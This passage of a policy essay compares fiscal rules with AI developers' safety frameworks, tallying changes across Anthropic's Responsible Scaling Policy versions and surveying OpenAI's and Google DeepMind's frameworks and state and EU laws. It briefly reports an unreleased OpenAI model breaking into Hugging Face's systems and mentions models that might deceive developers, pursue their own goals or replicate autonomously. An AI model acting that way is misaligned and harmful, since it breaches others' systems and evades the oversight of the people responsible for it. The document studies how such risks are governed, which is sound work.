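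The members of the European Union agreed in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 to keep annual deficits below 3 per cent of national income and public debt below 60 per cent. These two figures are consistent only if the economy grows by about 5 per cent a year in money terms. At that rate, a government that always borrows 3 per cent of income eventually has a debt of about 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60 per cent of income. If growth falls to 3 per cent, the same deficit eventually leads to a debt of about 100 per cent. Growth slowed in much of Europe, but the 3 per cent limit stayed, partly because changing it requires every member state to agree.

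Governments found ways around the limit instead. When France and Germany exceeded it in the early 2000s, their fellow finance ministers voted in November 2003 not to take the next step towards penalties. The Union loosened the surrounding rules in 2005 and rewrote them in 2024, shifting the emphasis to a separate spending path for each country, but it kept the 3% limit both times.

Poor compliance is common elsewhere too. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2022), a study by Davoodi and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that more than a hundred countries had a numerical fiscal rule by the end of 2021. It found that breaches of deficit and debt limits were large and widespread during the pandemic, and worse than after the 2008 financial crisis. It also found evidence from earlier crises that governments struggle greatly to get debt back below a limit. Many countries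 used escape clauses, which suspend a rule in an emergency, so some of these deviations were lawful and probably sensible.

A rule that governments often break may still influence them. The economist Wolf Heinrich Reuter found in 2015 that a group of European governments had complied with their national fiscal rules in only about half of the years he examined, but their budgets tended to move towards the limits after the rules came in. The number gave people a visible target to argue about, even though governments often missed it.

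### Changing who decides

In a 1992 study for the European Commission, the German economist Jürgen von Hagen compared the budget procedures of the twelve countries then in the European Community. He gave high scores to countries where the prime minister or finance minister could overrule colleagues, parliament had limited scope to add spending, the budget was transparent, and ministers couldn't easily change it during the year. Countries with higher scores tended to have smaller deficits and less debt.

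This fits the common-pool explanation, since a finance minister who answers for the whole £1 billion has a reason to refuse all ten projects. But the sample is only twelve countries, and voters who dislike debt could elect governments that both borrow less and adopt strict procedures. The finding is more convincing together with von Hagen's 1991 work on American states, in which states with legal debt limits tended to use more of the kinds of borrowing that the limits didn't cover. Officials could work around a numerical limit, whereas the procedural measures gave one official a reason to care about total borrowing.

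The two methods can also support each other. In later work with Ian Harden, von Hagen noted that coalition parties may refuse to let a finance minister from another party overrule them. They can get a similar result by negotiating a spending target for every ministry at the start and binding themselves to those targets. The targets are numbers, but the government sets them through a procedure it repeats for each budget.

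Charles Wyplosz, another economist, went further in *Fiscal Policy: Institutions versus Rules* (2005). He thought a numerical rule strict enough to control politicians would be too rigid in a recession, and a flexible one would not control them. He proposed an independent committee, modelled on those that set interest rates, that would set the size of the deficit each year and be required to keep debt sustainable. Elected politicians would still decide what to tax and what to fund. Few governments have been willing to hand over that much power. Today's fiscal councils mostly publish forecasts and judge whether the government is keeping its own rules.

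Britain's fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, was created in 2010. Governments have rewritten their numerical targets several times since then but have kept the office. In September 2022 the finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the office. The price of government bonds fell sharply, the Bank of England had to intervene, and Kwarteng lost his job within weeks. Investors were reacting to the unfunded tax cuts as well as to the missing forecast, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from skipping the forecast. A law passed in 2024 strengthened the procedure by ensuring that the office can assess any major fiscal announcement.

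AI developers have something like the ministers' problem, because they keep the revenue from a release but share the danger with everybody. A chief executive who approves a Risk Report is like a minister with a project rather than the finance minister, because nobody has made her responsible for the total risk from all companies. Von Hagen's work suggests that more detailed reporting inside each company would not fix this. Someone with authority over several companies, such as a regulator, would have to be responsible for the total risk.

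The comparison has limits. Official statistics measure deficits in money every year, and a government that borrows too much this year can borrow less next year. No agency publishes the total risk from AI, and taking less risk later can't make up for a catastrophe. Investors also sold government bonds within days of Kwarteng's mini-budget, whereas an AI company's investors may be pleased if it releases a model early.

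### What stood behind these procedures

The right limit for soot changed slowly enough that a five-year review cycle was useful even when reviews ran late. The EPA has changed its annual soot limit twice since 1997, whereas Anthropic reworded two of its thresholds between May and July 2026. The 2024 soot decision was still in dispute 33 months later. If a threshold for automated AI research spent that long in court, it would probably end up applying to models that nobody used any more. AI needs shorter review periods than those in the Clean Air Act, and a faster way to settle disputes than American courts.

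The air procedure also bound an agency that wanted to escape it, because outsiders could sue and a judge could refuse the agency. Without that right to sue, the agency could have dropped the limit of 9 itself in November 2025 instead of asking a court to do so. A company's voluntary policy gives citizens no such right. Legal force alone achieved little where outsiders did not want to sue, as with the reviews now overdue, or where no one filed a petition for decades, as with the food dye.

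These records support giving somebody a legal right to demand the next review, and protecting reviewers from dismissal by the people whose decisions they review. Locking in only the requirement to hold a review would have permitted nearly everything that happened to the EPA's advisers. The records can't show how a procedure would perform without a goal, because every procedure in them had one. The EPA has to protect health, and von Hagen's finance ministers already wanted to limit borrowing. The records also don't show that numbers are useless, since Reuter's governments moved towards their numerical limits even though they often broke them.

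## What AI developers revised between 2023 and 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The first lasted almost thirteen months, and version 3.0 lasted 37 days. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The EPA has made the same number of decisions on its annual soot limit since 1997. Zinner was still working from version 3.4 in mid-November.

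If thresholds go out of date and procedures don't, Anthropic's revisions between 2023 and 2026 should have corrected thresholds and left procedures alone. The company lists its changes at the back of the policy, usually with reasons, so readers can check this.

### Thirty-four changes

The table below covers the changes that Anthropic lists, apart from minor edits. A change counts as "tightened" if Anthropic must now do more or share a decision it used to make alone, "loosened" if it may now do less, and "clarified" if the direction is unclear or the meaning stayed roughly the same. Anthropic's log describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite, so the four entries for that version come from the company's account elsewhere in the policy. An AI Safety Level is a package of safeguards. Level 3 is for models that might help people make weapons, and level 2 is lighter.

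| Version | Change | Kind | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | "AI Safety Level" now means a set of safeguards, not also a class of models | Safeguard | Clarified |
| 2.0 | Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | Threshold | Loosened |
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Tightened |
| 2.0 | A reasoned case replaces tests named in advance | Procedure | Loosened |
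| 2.0 | Evaluation interval grows from three months to six | Procedure | Loosened |
| 2.0 | General testing standards replace specific ones | Procedure | Loosened |
| 2.0 | Level 3 safeguards specify results, not measures | Safeguard | Loosened |
| 2.0 | Level 3 security lists which attackers it covers | Safeguard | Clarified |
| 2.0 | Level 2 security drops two kinds of attack | Safeguard | Loosened |
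| 2.0 | Lighter level 3 protections for internal and trusted users | Safeguard | Loosened |
| 2.0 | New reports on capabilities and safeguards | Procedure | Tightened |
| 2.0 | More internal criticism and outside advice | Procedure | Tightened |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Threshold | Tightened |
| 2.1 | AI research threshold splits in two | Threshold | Clarified |
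| 2.1 | Each safeguard upgrade prompts a review of all thresholds | Procedure | Tightened |
| 2.1 | No more duty to write the next level's tests in advance | Procedure | Loosened |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Level 3 security excludes more insiders | Safeguard | Loosened |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Promise to keep risk acceptable whatever rivals do ends | Safeguard | Loosened |
| 3.0 | Arguments replace lists of future controls | Safeguard | Loosened |
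| 3.0 | Public roadmap of safety goals | Procedure | Tightened |
| 3.0 | Regular Risk Reports | Procedure | Tightened |
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Automated research threshold reworded | Threshold | Clarified |
| 3.1 | Use of staff comments on Risk Reports | Procedure | Clarified |
| 3.1 | Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it | Safeguard | Clarified |
| 3.2 (29 April 2026) | Trust may ask for external review | Procedure | Tightened |
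| 3.2 | Trust approves the reviewers | Procedure | Tightened |
| 3.2 | Trust receives regular briefings | Procedure | Tightened |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Novel weapons threshold reworded | Threshold | Clarified |
| 3.3 | Rules on updates between Risk Reports refined | Procedure | Clarified |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Automated research threshold reworded again | Threshold | Loosened |
| 3.4 | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular-clearance staff | Procedure | Loosened |
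| 3.4 | Risk Reports may stop 30 days before publication | Procedure | Loosened |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Procedure | Tightened |
| 3.4 | Several external reviewers may divide a report | Procedure | Clarified |

The totals are as follows.

| | Tightened | Loosened | Clarified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Safeguards | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
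| Procedures | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| All | 11 | 14 | 9 | 34 |

Anthropic amended its procedures more often than its thresholds. Procedures account for more than half of the changes, partly because the policy contains more of them. The bigger difference is in direction, since Anthropic tightened procedures more often than it loosened them but never clearly tightened a safeguard.

Some of the labels are debatable. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic ran tests it had named in advance. Since October 2024, it has had to make a positive case that a model is far enough below each threshold. This change puts a heavier burden of proof on the company, but outsiders no longer know beforehand which tests will count. It is listed above as a loosening, though a reader who cares most about the burden of proof would call it a tightening. The 2024 change to level 3 safeguards, which replaced required measures with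 required results, might also belong in another column, because a result can be harder to achieve than a measure.

The totals also depend on what counts as one change. Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust three new rights in a single update, and if these counted as one change, the total for procedures would be seven tightened and six loosened. The safeguards row is harder to even out by recounting. Anthropic did add detail in March 2025 about the safeguards it would require for automated research, but that entry is mainly about the threshold.

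None of this means that Anthropic's actual protections got weaker. A company can strengthen its filters without changing the rule that requires them, and Anthropic put its level 3 protections into operation in May 2025 under rules it already had. Since February 2026 it has also kept many of its safety goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system for finding ways past its weapons filters and comparing it with the outsiders who earn rewards for finding them. But Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as public goals, not hard commitments, and promises only to "strive" not to lower a goal for being too difficult.

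### One threshold that wouldn't keep still

Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication, which means copying itself, obtaining money or computing power, and continuing to run without human help. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which leads only to more testing and faster preparation. The company said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger, and no longer thought the abilities it had described called for level 3 protections.

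This looks like an honest correction, since Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in the same revision. A company that had locked in its 2023 thresholds would have had to keep one that its own authors considered a stopgap.

In March 2025, Anthropic split the replacement threshold into one for AI that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

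If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Because of its doubts, Anthropic had already promised to report on that risk for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, the version 3.0 rewrite removed the entry-level threshold, which had become too unclear to use, but kept the analysis as a regular part of the Risk Reports.

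That is some of the best evidence in Anthropic's record for entrenching procedures. The drawback is that nothing now triggers a warning when a model reaches the level of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic itself suggests in version 3.4 that earlier or more measurable thresholds for automated research might be sensible.

The higher threshold went through three wordings in less than five months.

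| Version | What counted as dramatic acceleration | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one | It could mean twice the progress or researchers who are twice as productive |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast | It left open what happens if AI only keeps progress from slowing down |
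| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI | Both comparisons depend on estimates of progress without AI |

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers could become twice as productive and still fall well short of this, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the progress it produces.

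The July wording settled a different case. Suppose the pace of progress would have halved because good ideas had become harder to find, but AI tools kept it steady. The pace is then double what it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, since the trend might continue rather than speed up. The decision fits the company's stated aim of catching the start of AI improving itself faster and faster. It also allows AI to take over much of the research without reaching the threshold, as long as overall progress doesn't accelerate and the models can't replace the entire research staff at a competitive cost.

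The threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons has kept almost the same wording since October 2024, as the toy model suggests it would. But the early weapons thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, while the one in version 3.4 covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's log has no separate entry for this narrowing or for the loss of the entry-level research threshold. If both are counted with the listed changes, Anthropic loosened four thresholds and tightened two.

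### Narrower promises about safeguards

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its level 3 security had to withstand. It excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, where previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state. Eight days later it applied level 3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

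Anthropic lowered a requirement just before having to meet it, which is suspicious, but its published reasons are plausible. The weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the filters than from a theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. Readers can judge whether these reasons make sense, but they can't tell whether Anthropic would have thought of them if level 3 had been a year away.

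The February 2026 rewrite made a much larger change. Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back a dangerous model regardless of what its competitors did, and it now commits to delay in two situations. First, if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

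Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor has weak protections. In that case, Anthropic has no lead to give up and no duty to match the others. The promises also do not apply without good evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply.

Anthropic made explicit in April that it may still choose to pause. It did something similar in November 2026, when it postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It wanted time to improve cybersecurity and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend), and it moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to this work. It said no safety incident prompted the delay.

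So a company can slow down without a rule requiring it to. Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time, but until then Anthropic could skip the next delay without amending its policy, and outsiders can't count on one.

### Procedures wear out too

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy and found four shortfalls, all involving testing. It had run one round of evaluations late, and it had replaced some tasks for measuring autonomy when the policy arguably required an amendment first. Some of its tests also omitted basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers.

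The last shortfall involved a safety margin that Anthropic's tests in one area of risk weren't designed to show. The 2023 policy required tests that would still be reassuring if a model grew sixfold in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic concluded that nobody yet knew how to measure such a margin with confidence, so version 2.0 dropped the figure. It also dropped a rule that set the effort spent on drawing out a model's abilities at 1 per cent of compute, because specific methods may go out of date as research advances.

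The procedures that have lasted since 2023 are more general. GovAI notes that the first policy committed Anthropic to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer and updating the policy regularly, and that both commitments remained through version 2.2; they are also in version 3.4. The duty to test every new model for dangerous abilities has lasted too, although hardly any of its original details have. For example, the requirement to test every three months with a sixfold margin lasted about a year. Anyone who wants to entrench a procedure could therefore entrench the general duty and leave such details open to revision.

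Commitments worded in general terms can still be weakened, though. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to show the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular security clearance. It must now show it to at least 200 employees, and the rest of that group receives a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites sensitive information and the company's growth, which are reasonable grounds for limiting access. But the employees who see the complete report are best placed to object if the public version hides something important, and a fixed minimum covers a smaller share of staff as the company grows. It would be 10% of a company with 2,000 employees and 2% of one with 10,000.

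Some of the procedures counted as tightened were also already wholly or partly company practice. When Anthropic made it compulsory to disclose redactions, it noted that its previous Risk Report had already done so. The Risk Reports grew partly out of reports it had begun publishing because it couldn't confidently rule out that a model had reached the entry-level threshold. Making an existing practice mandatory makes it harder to abandon, but doesn't change what the company does that year.

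The trust's right to approve reviewers is different because it took a choice away from Anthropic's managers. Of the nine tightened procedures, a less cautious management would probably regret this one most.

### Karnofsky's case for version 3

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the rewrite when it came out. He conceded that people would be upset to see Anthropic move away from hard commitments, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar promises.

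He thinks rigid commitments distort a company's priorities, because staff have to do what a commitment requires even after they learn that something else would reduce the risk more. The rushed testing under Anthropic's three-month deadline is a good example. However, Anthropic counts the pressure its earlier policy put on the company as a success, and says it designed the roadmap to keep that pressure up. A commitment that never changed anyone's priorities would be pointless, so the problem is with commitments that force people to do work that no longer helps.

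Karnofsky also argues that a rigid commitment creates pressure not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. If the declaration would stop a release, everyone with a stake in the release has a reason to find the evidence inconclusive, and they could do so without lying. Anthropic described its judgement on Opus 4.6 as subjective, and people making a subjective judgement can easily keep asking for one more test.

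Milder consequences reduce the pressure on a company to deny that a model has crossed a risk threshold, but they also make an admission less useful. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold. Under a strict rule, the company admits this half the time and then stops in four cases out of five, so it stops 40 per cent of the time. Under a mild rule, it always admits the crossing but stops in only one case out of five, or 20 per cent of the time. The strict rule is better in this example, even though it makes the company less honest. If the pressure were so strong that the company admitted only one crossing in five under the strict rule, it would stop just 16 per cent of the time, and the mild rule would be slightly better. Karnofsky's argument depends on how much strict consequences discourage admissions, which nobody has measured.

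Anthropic's declaration of 10 November slightly supports his view. After version 3 replaced a duty to stop with a list of plans, the company was willing to declare a threshold met based on forecasts. The declaration also makes it harder to believe that Anthropic reworded the threshold in July to avoid ever having to admit reaching it.

But the declaration appeared in a document for investors. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, relaying a report by Gizmodo, gives 19 November as the planned first day of trading in Anthropic's shares. In its filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice an acceleration in its research only afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. A company about to sell shares can face lawsuits if it hides a risk it knows about, so American securities law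 may explain this candour at least as well as the softer policy does.

Version 3 also matters outside Anthropic because, as GovAI observes, safety frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. If a law only requires a company to write a framework and comply with it, as the passage from California's Senate Bill 53 does, the company can follow Anthropic's example, make its promises conditional, and comply with the weaker version. Such a law would not preserve the commitment that made the early frameworks attractive.

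### OpenAI rewrites, Google DeepMind adds

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and labelled it a beta. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model's risk from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

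In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the four levels to two, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It added self-improving AI to the risks it tracked and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a group for further study. It also said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the rules wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

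OpenAI made its promises partly dependent on competitors ten months before Anthropic did. It attached a short procedure to the exception, so outsiders should at least hear when OpenAI uses it.

OpenAI announced another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023, and that the breach was not the only reason for the rewrite. The company was also strengthening its monitoring and building in safeguards earlier in development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing required for the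 new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

The old thresholds were still useful, however. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the Critical level for cyberattacks to a model for the first time. The company had written that level when no model came near it. It did have to rework the monitoring and security around the models in a hurry, and these seem to have become outdated sooner than the verbal threshold.

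A developer can also change how a procedure works without editing its text. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Comparing versions of the framework couldn't show which account is right, because an evaluation by a team that had lost its experts would satisfy the same clause as before.

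Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework's thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In February, Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each threshold and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. In September, it extended its safety reviews from releases to some large-scale internal uses of models.

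The September version also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework, preferring to address it through rules on how people use its products. Two leading developers had thus moved in opposite directions on whether a similar ability needed a threshold, though both still required evaluations before release.

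## What holds a procedure in place, and how a threshold changes under it

Anthropic can change any part of its Responsible Scaling Policy through the same process, so abolishing Risk Reports would take no more steps than rewording a threshold. Under version 3.4, no manager can rewrite the policy alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

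A rule that protects a decision should be at least as hard to change as the decision is to make, but the trust's veto doesn't meet this standard. The trust can veto the choice of external reviewers and some Risk Reports, but it only has to be consulted on amendments. The board could listen to the trust's objections, delete its veto, and then take the decision the trust had blocked. That would be embarrassing, since the deletion would appear in the change log, and the trust has some influence over the board because Anthropic gave it the power to elect some of the board's members.

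Some changes in practice need no amendment, because the Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy. Outsiders also get no time to object. Version 3.0, which made Anthropic's promise to pause conditional, took effect the day Anthropic announced it.

### Locks that a company can't open alone

Laws and legal agreements now fix parts of the procedure from outside the company. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require large developers to have a safety framework. The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reached agreements with OpenAI in October 2025.

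| Lock | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Who can change it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 53 | Developers write, publish and follow a framework, review it yearly and justify material changes | Thresholds, safeguards and choice of reviewers | The state legislature; Congress can override it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same duties, plus registration with a state office | The same | The state legislature; the office can add reporting duties; Congress can override it | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
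| EU Code of Practice | Signatories analyse risks, set criteria for accepting them and decide by those criteria | How strict the criteria are | The EU's AI Office oversees revisions; a company may also comply with the Act in another way | Fines under the AI Act of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Agreements with OpenAI | Who oversees safety, and which interests directors may consider | Thresholds and safeguards | OpenAI and the attorneys general | A court case |

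The Californian law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the framework's own revision (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define a material modification.

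With 30 days to explain a change, a developer could loosen a threshold on 1 June, release a model under the new threshold on 2 June and publish its justification on 1 July. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment along with the model, which might reveal part of the change, but the law doesn't require it to justify the change first. Anthropic's policy is stricter about timing, since the new text has to be public by the day it takes effect.

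The fines are small for companies of this size. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must have a framework, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can seek a fine. Employees can sue if a company punishes them for reporting a danger, but an outside group that notices a missing justification can't sue, as environmental groups did when the EPA missed its deadlines.

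California made the thresholds in the law itself harder to change than the ones developers set. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An earlier draft let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, a state department recommends updates each year, but the legislature has to pass a bill to adopt them.

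The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of the Californian text but gives officials more power. In both states, developers send the government summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. California lets the company control that number in the procedure, since a developer may choose another reasonable schedule and need only inform the state. New York gives that control to an official, because the new office has to agree to a different schedule.

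Both states weakened their penalties before settling on a final text. California cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before the law passed, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's legislature first approved fines of $10 million and $30 million, which an amendment reduced to $1 million and $3 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The version the legislature first passed also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the amended version dropped that ban. New York had a good reason to match California, because companies would otherwise have to follow two sets of rules. Even so, the negotiations left the duties to write and publish intact while reducing the fines and removing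 the one substantive limit, which fits the earlier suspicion that people agree on procedures partly because procedures place little burden on them.

### Criteria in Brussels, directors in Delaware

Unlike the American laws, the European Code commits signatories to setting criteria for when a risk is acceptable and using them to decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model (the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists all the commitments). A signatory whose model failed those criteria would break the Code by proceeding. However, signatories write their own criteria and may revise them.

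A company can also decline to sign the Code, but the AI Act would still require it to assess and reduce severe risks, and it would have to show by other means that it was doing so. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to demand information, inspect models and order recalls was due to begin on 2 August 2026. Following the Code doesn't prove compliance with the Act, so the Commission could in principle accept that a developer had followed every step and still find the developer's criteria too lax. The fines are also on a different scale, and a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face one of €300 million.

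The agreements with OpenAI bind only that company. They came about because OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, under the control of its nonprofit parent. The attorneys general could have sued to stop the change, but they agreed not to on certain conditions.

Some of the conditions concern the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards or halt a release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of that committee, would not sit on the company's board. Under a memorandum published by the California Department of Justice (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and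 security issues. OpenAI has to put this rule in its certificate of incorporation, which makes the rule harder to drop than a policy on its website.

*The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports that the nonprofit must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it accepts any restriction of its rights over the company, and that directors must report to them regularly. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, quotes the remark with approval in its *November Update*.

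This lock comes closest to the kind that the record of the EPA's advisers supports, because it protects the people in the procedure as well as the steps. But most of the nonprofit's directors may also sit on the company's board. The mission, to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, is also broad enough to support almost any decision. A director who believes that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals can vote for an early release without considering shareholders.

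All of the American locks also depend on Congress. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the common core of the state laws and then override them. Khan (2026) warned in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, that Congress could override the state laws in a day, but the federal replacement relied on tests that nobody had yet developed. For some years there might be neither state laws nor a working federal replacement.

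### Why companies keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legal compliance document separate from their voluntary framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it says shows how its practices match California and EU requirements. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic gives a similar reason for the separation. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while California defines the term by a number of casualties and a dollar amount. Anthropic prefers to address such definitions elsewhere rather than include all its legal obligations in its main policy.

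Keeping the compliance document separate from the voluntary policy is sensible, but it has a legal side effect. California can fine a developer for breaking its own "frontier AI framework". If only the compliance document legally counts as that framework, the state probably can't fine a company for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, and the company can probably drop the promise without publishing the justification the law would otherwise require. The law still gives some protection, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company could violate that rule by advertising a safeguard it didn't have, in either document, but would not violate it by openly withdrawing the safeguard.

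Merging the compliance document with the voluntary one might make things worse, because if every ambitious goal could lead to a fine, lawyers would advise developers to publish fewer of them. Legislators could instead require a developer to state in its compliance document which promises in the voluntary one are legally binding. Readers would then at least know which changes the developer had to explain to them.

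### Moving a number in Brussels

The European Union already has a legal threshold that is easier to change than the procedure around it. The AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can change this number by a delegated act, a regulation that a law authorises it to make on a specified point. Changing the duties requires new legislation passed by the European Parliament and the member governments.

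One good reason to keep the number adjustable is that it can become too high to catch a fixed level of danger and, at the same time, too low to pick out the leading models. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, after two years a developer would need only a ninth of the computing power to train an equally capable model, so a model as dangerous as the ones the legislators had in mind could fall well below the threshold. The largest companies also use more computing power each year, so more and more of the models above the threshold are no longer close to the most advanced.

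Suppose the Commission decides in January 2027 to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. It needs a reason of the kind the Act mentions, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It consults experts from the member states and normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. If it adopts the change on 1 April, Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, have until 1 July to object, and either can extend the period to 1 October. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the change, and the Council needs a qualified majority. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. A company that finishes training a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in May has the extra duties in the meantime, because the old threshold applies until the new one takes effect.

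Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research twice in the time the Commission would need to change this one once. But the Act lets officials correct a bad result in one case while the number is still wrong. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can add individual models below the threshold to the group. Most company thresholds have no similar provisions for individual models.

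The figure has been 10²⁵ since the Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission still used it in its guidelines of July 2025. The Commission can change the figure, but Parliament or the Council can revoke that power at any time, and the power lapses after five years if either opposes its renewal.

### More than one amendment rule

Constitutions have used the same idea for much longer. *Tiered Constitutional Design* (2018), by Rosalind Dixon and David Landau, examines constitutions that make some provisions harder to amend than others. This lets a country correct ordinary provisions easily without exposing the foundations of its democracy to whichever party wins the next election. In South Africa, most amendments need two thirds of the National Assembly, while changing the founding values takes three quarters and the support of six of the nine provinces.

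South Africa's drafters also applied the three-quarters rule to changes to the rule itself. Otherwise, two thirds of the Assembly could have abolished that rule and then rewritten the founding values. Anthropic's policy lacks this protection, so the board can remove the trust's veto without the trust's consent.

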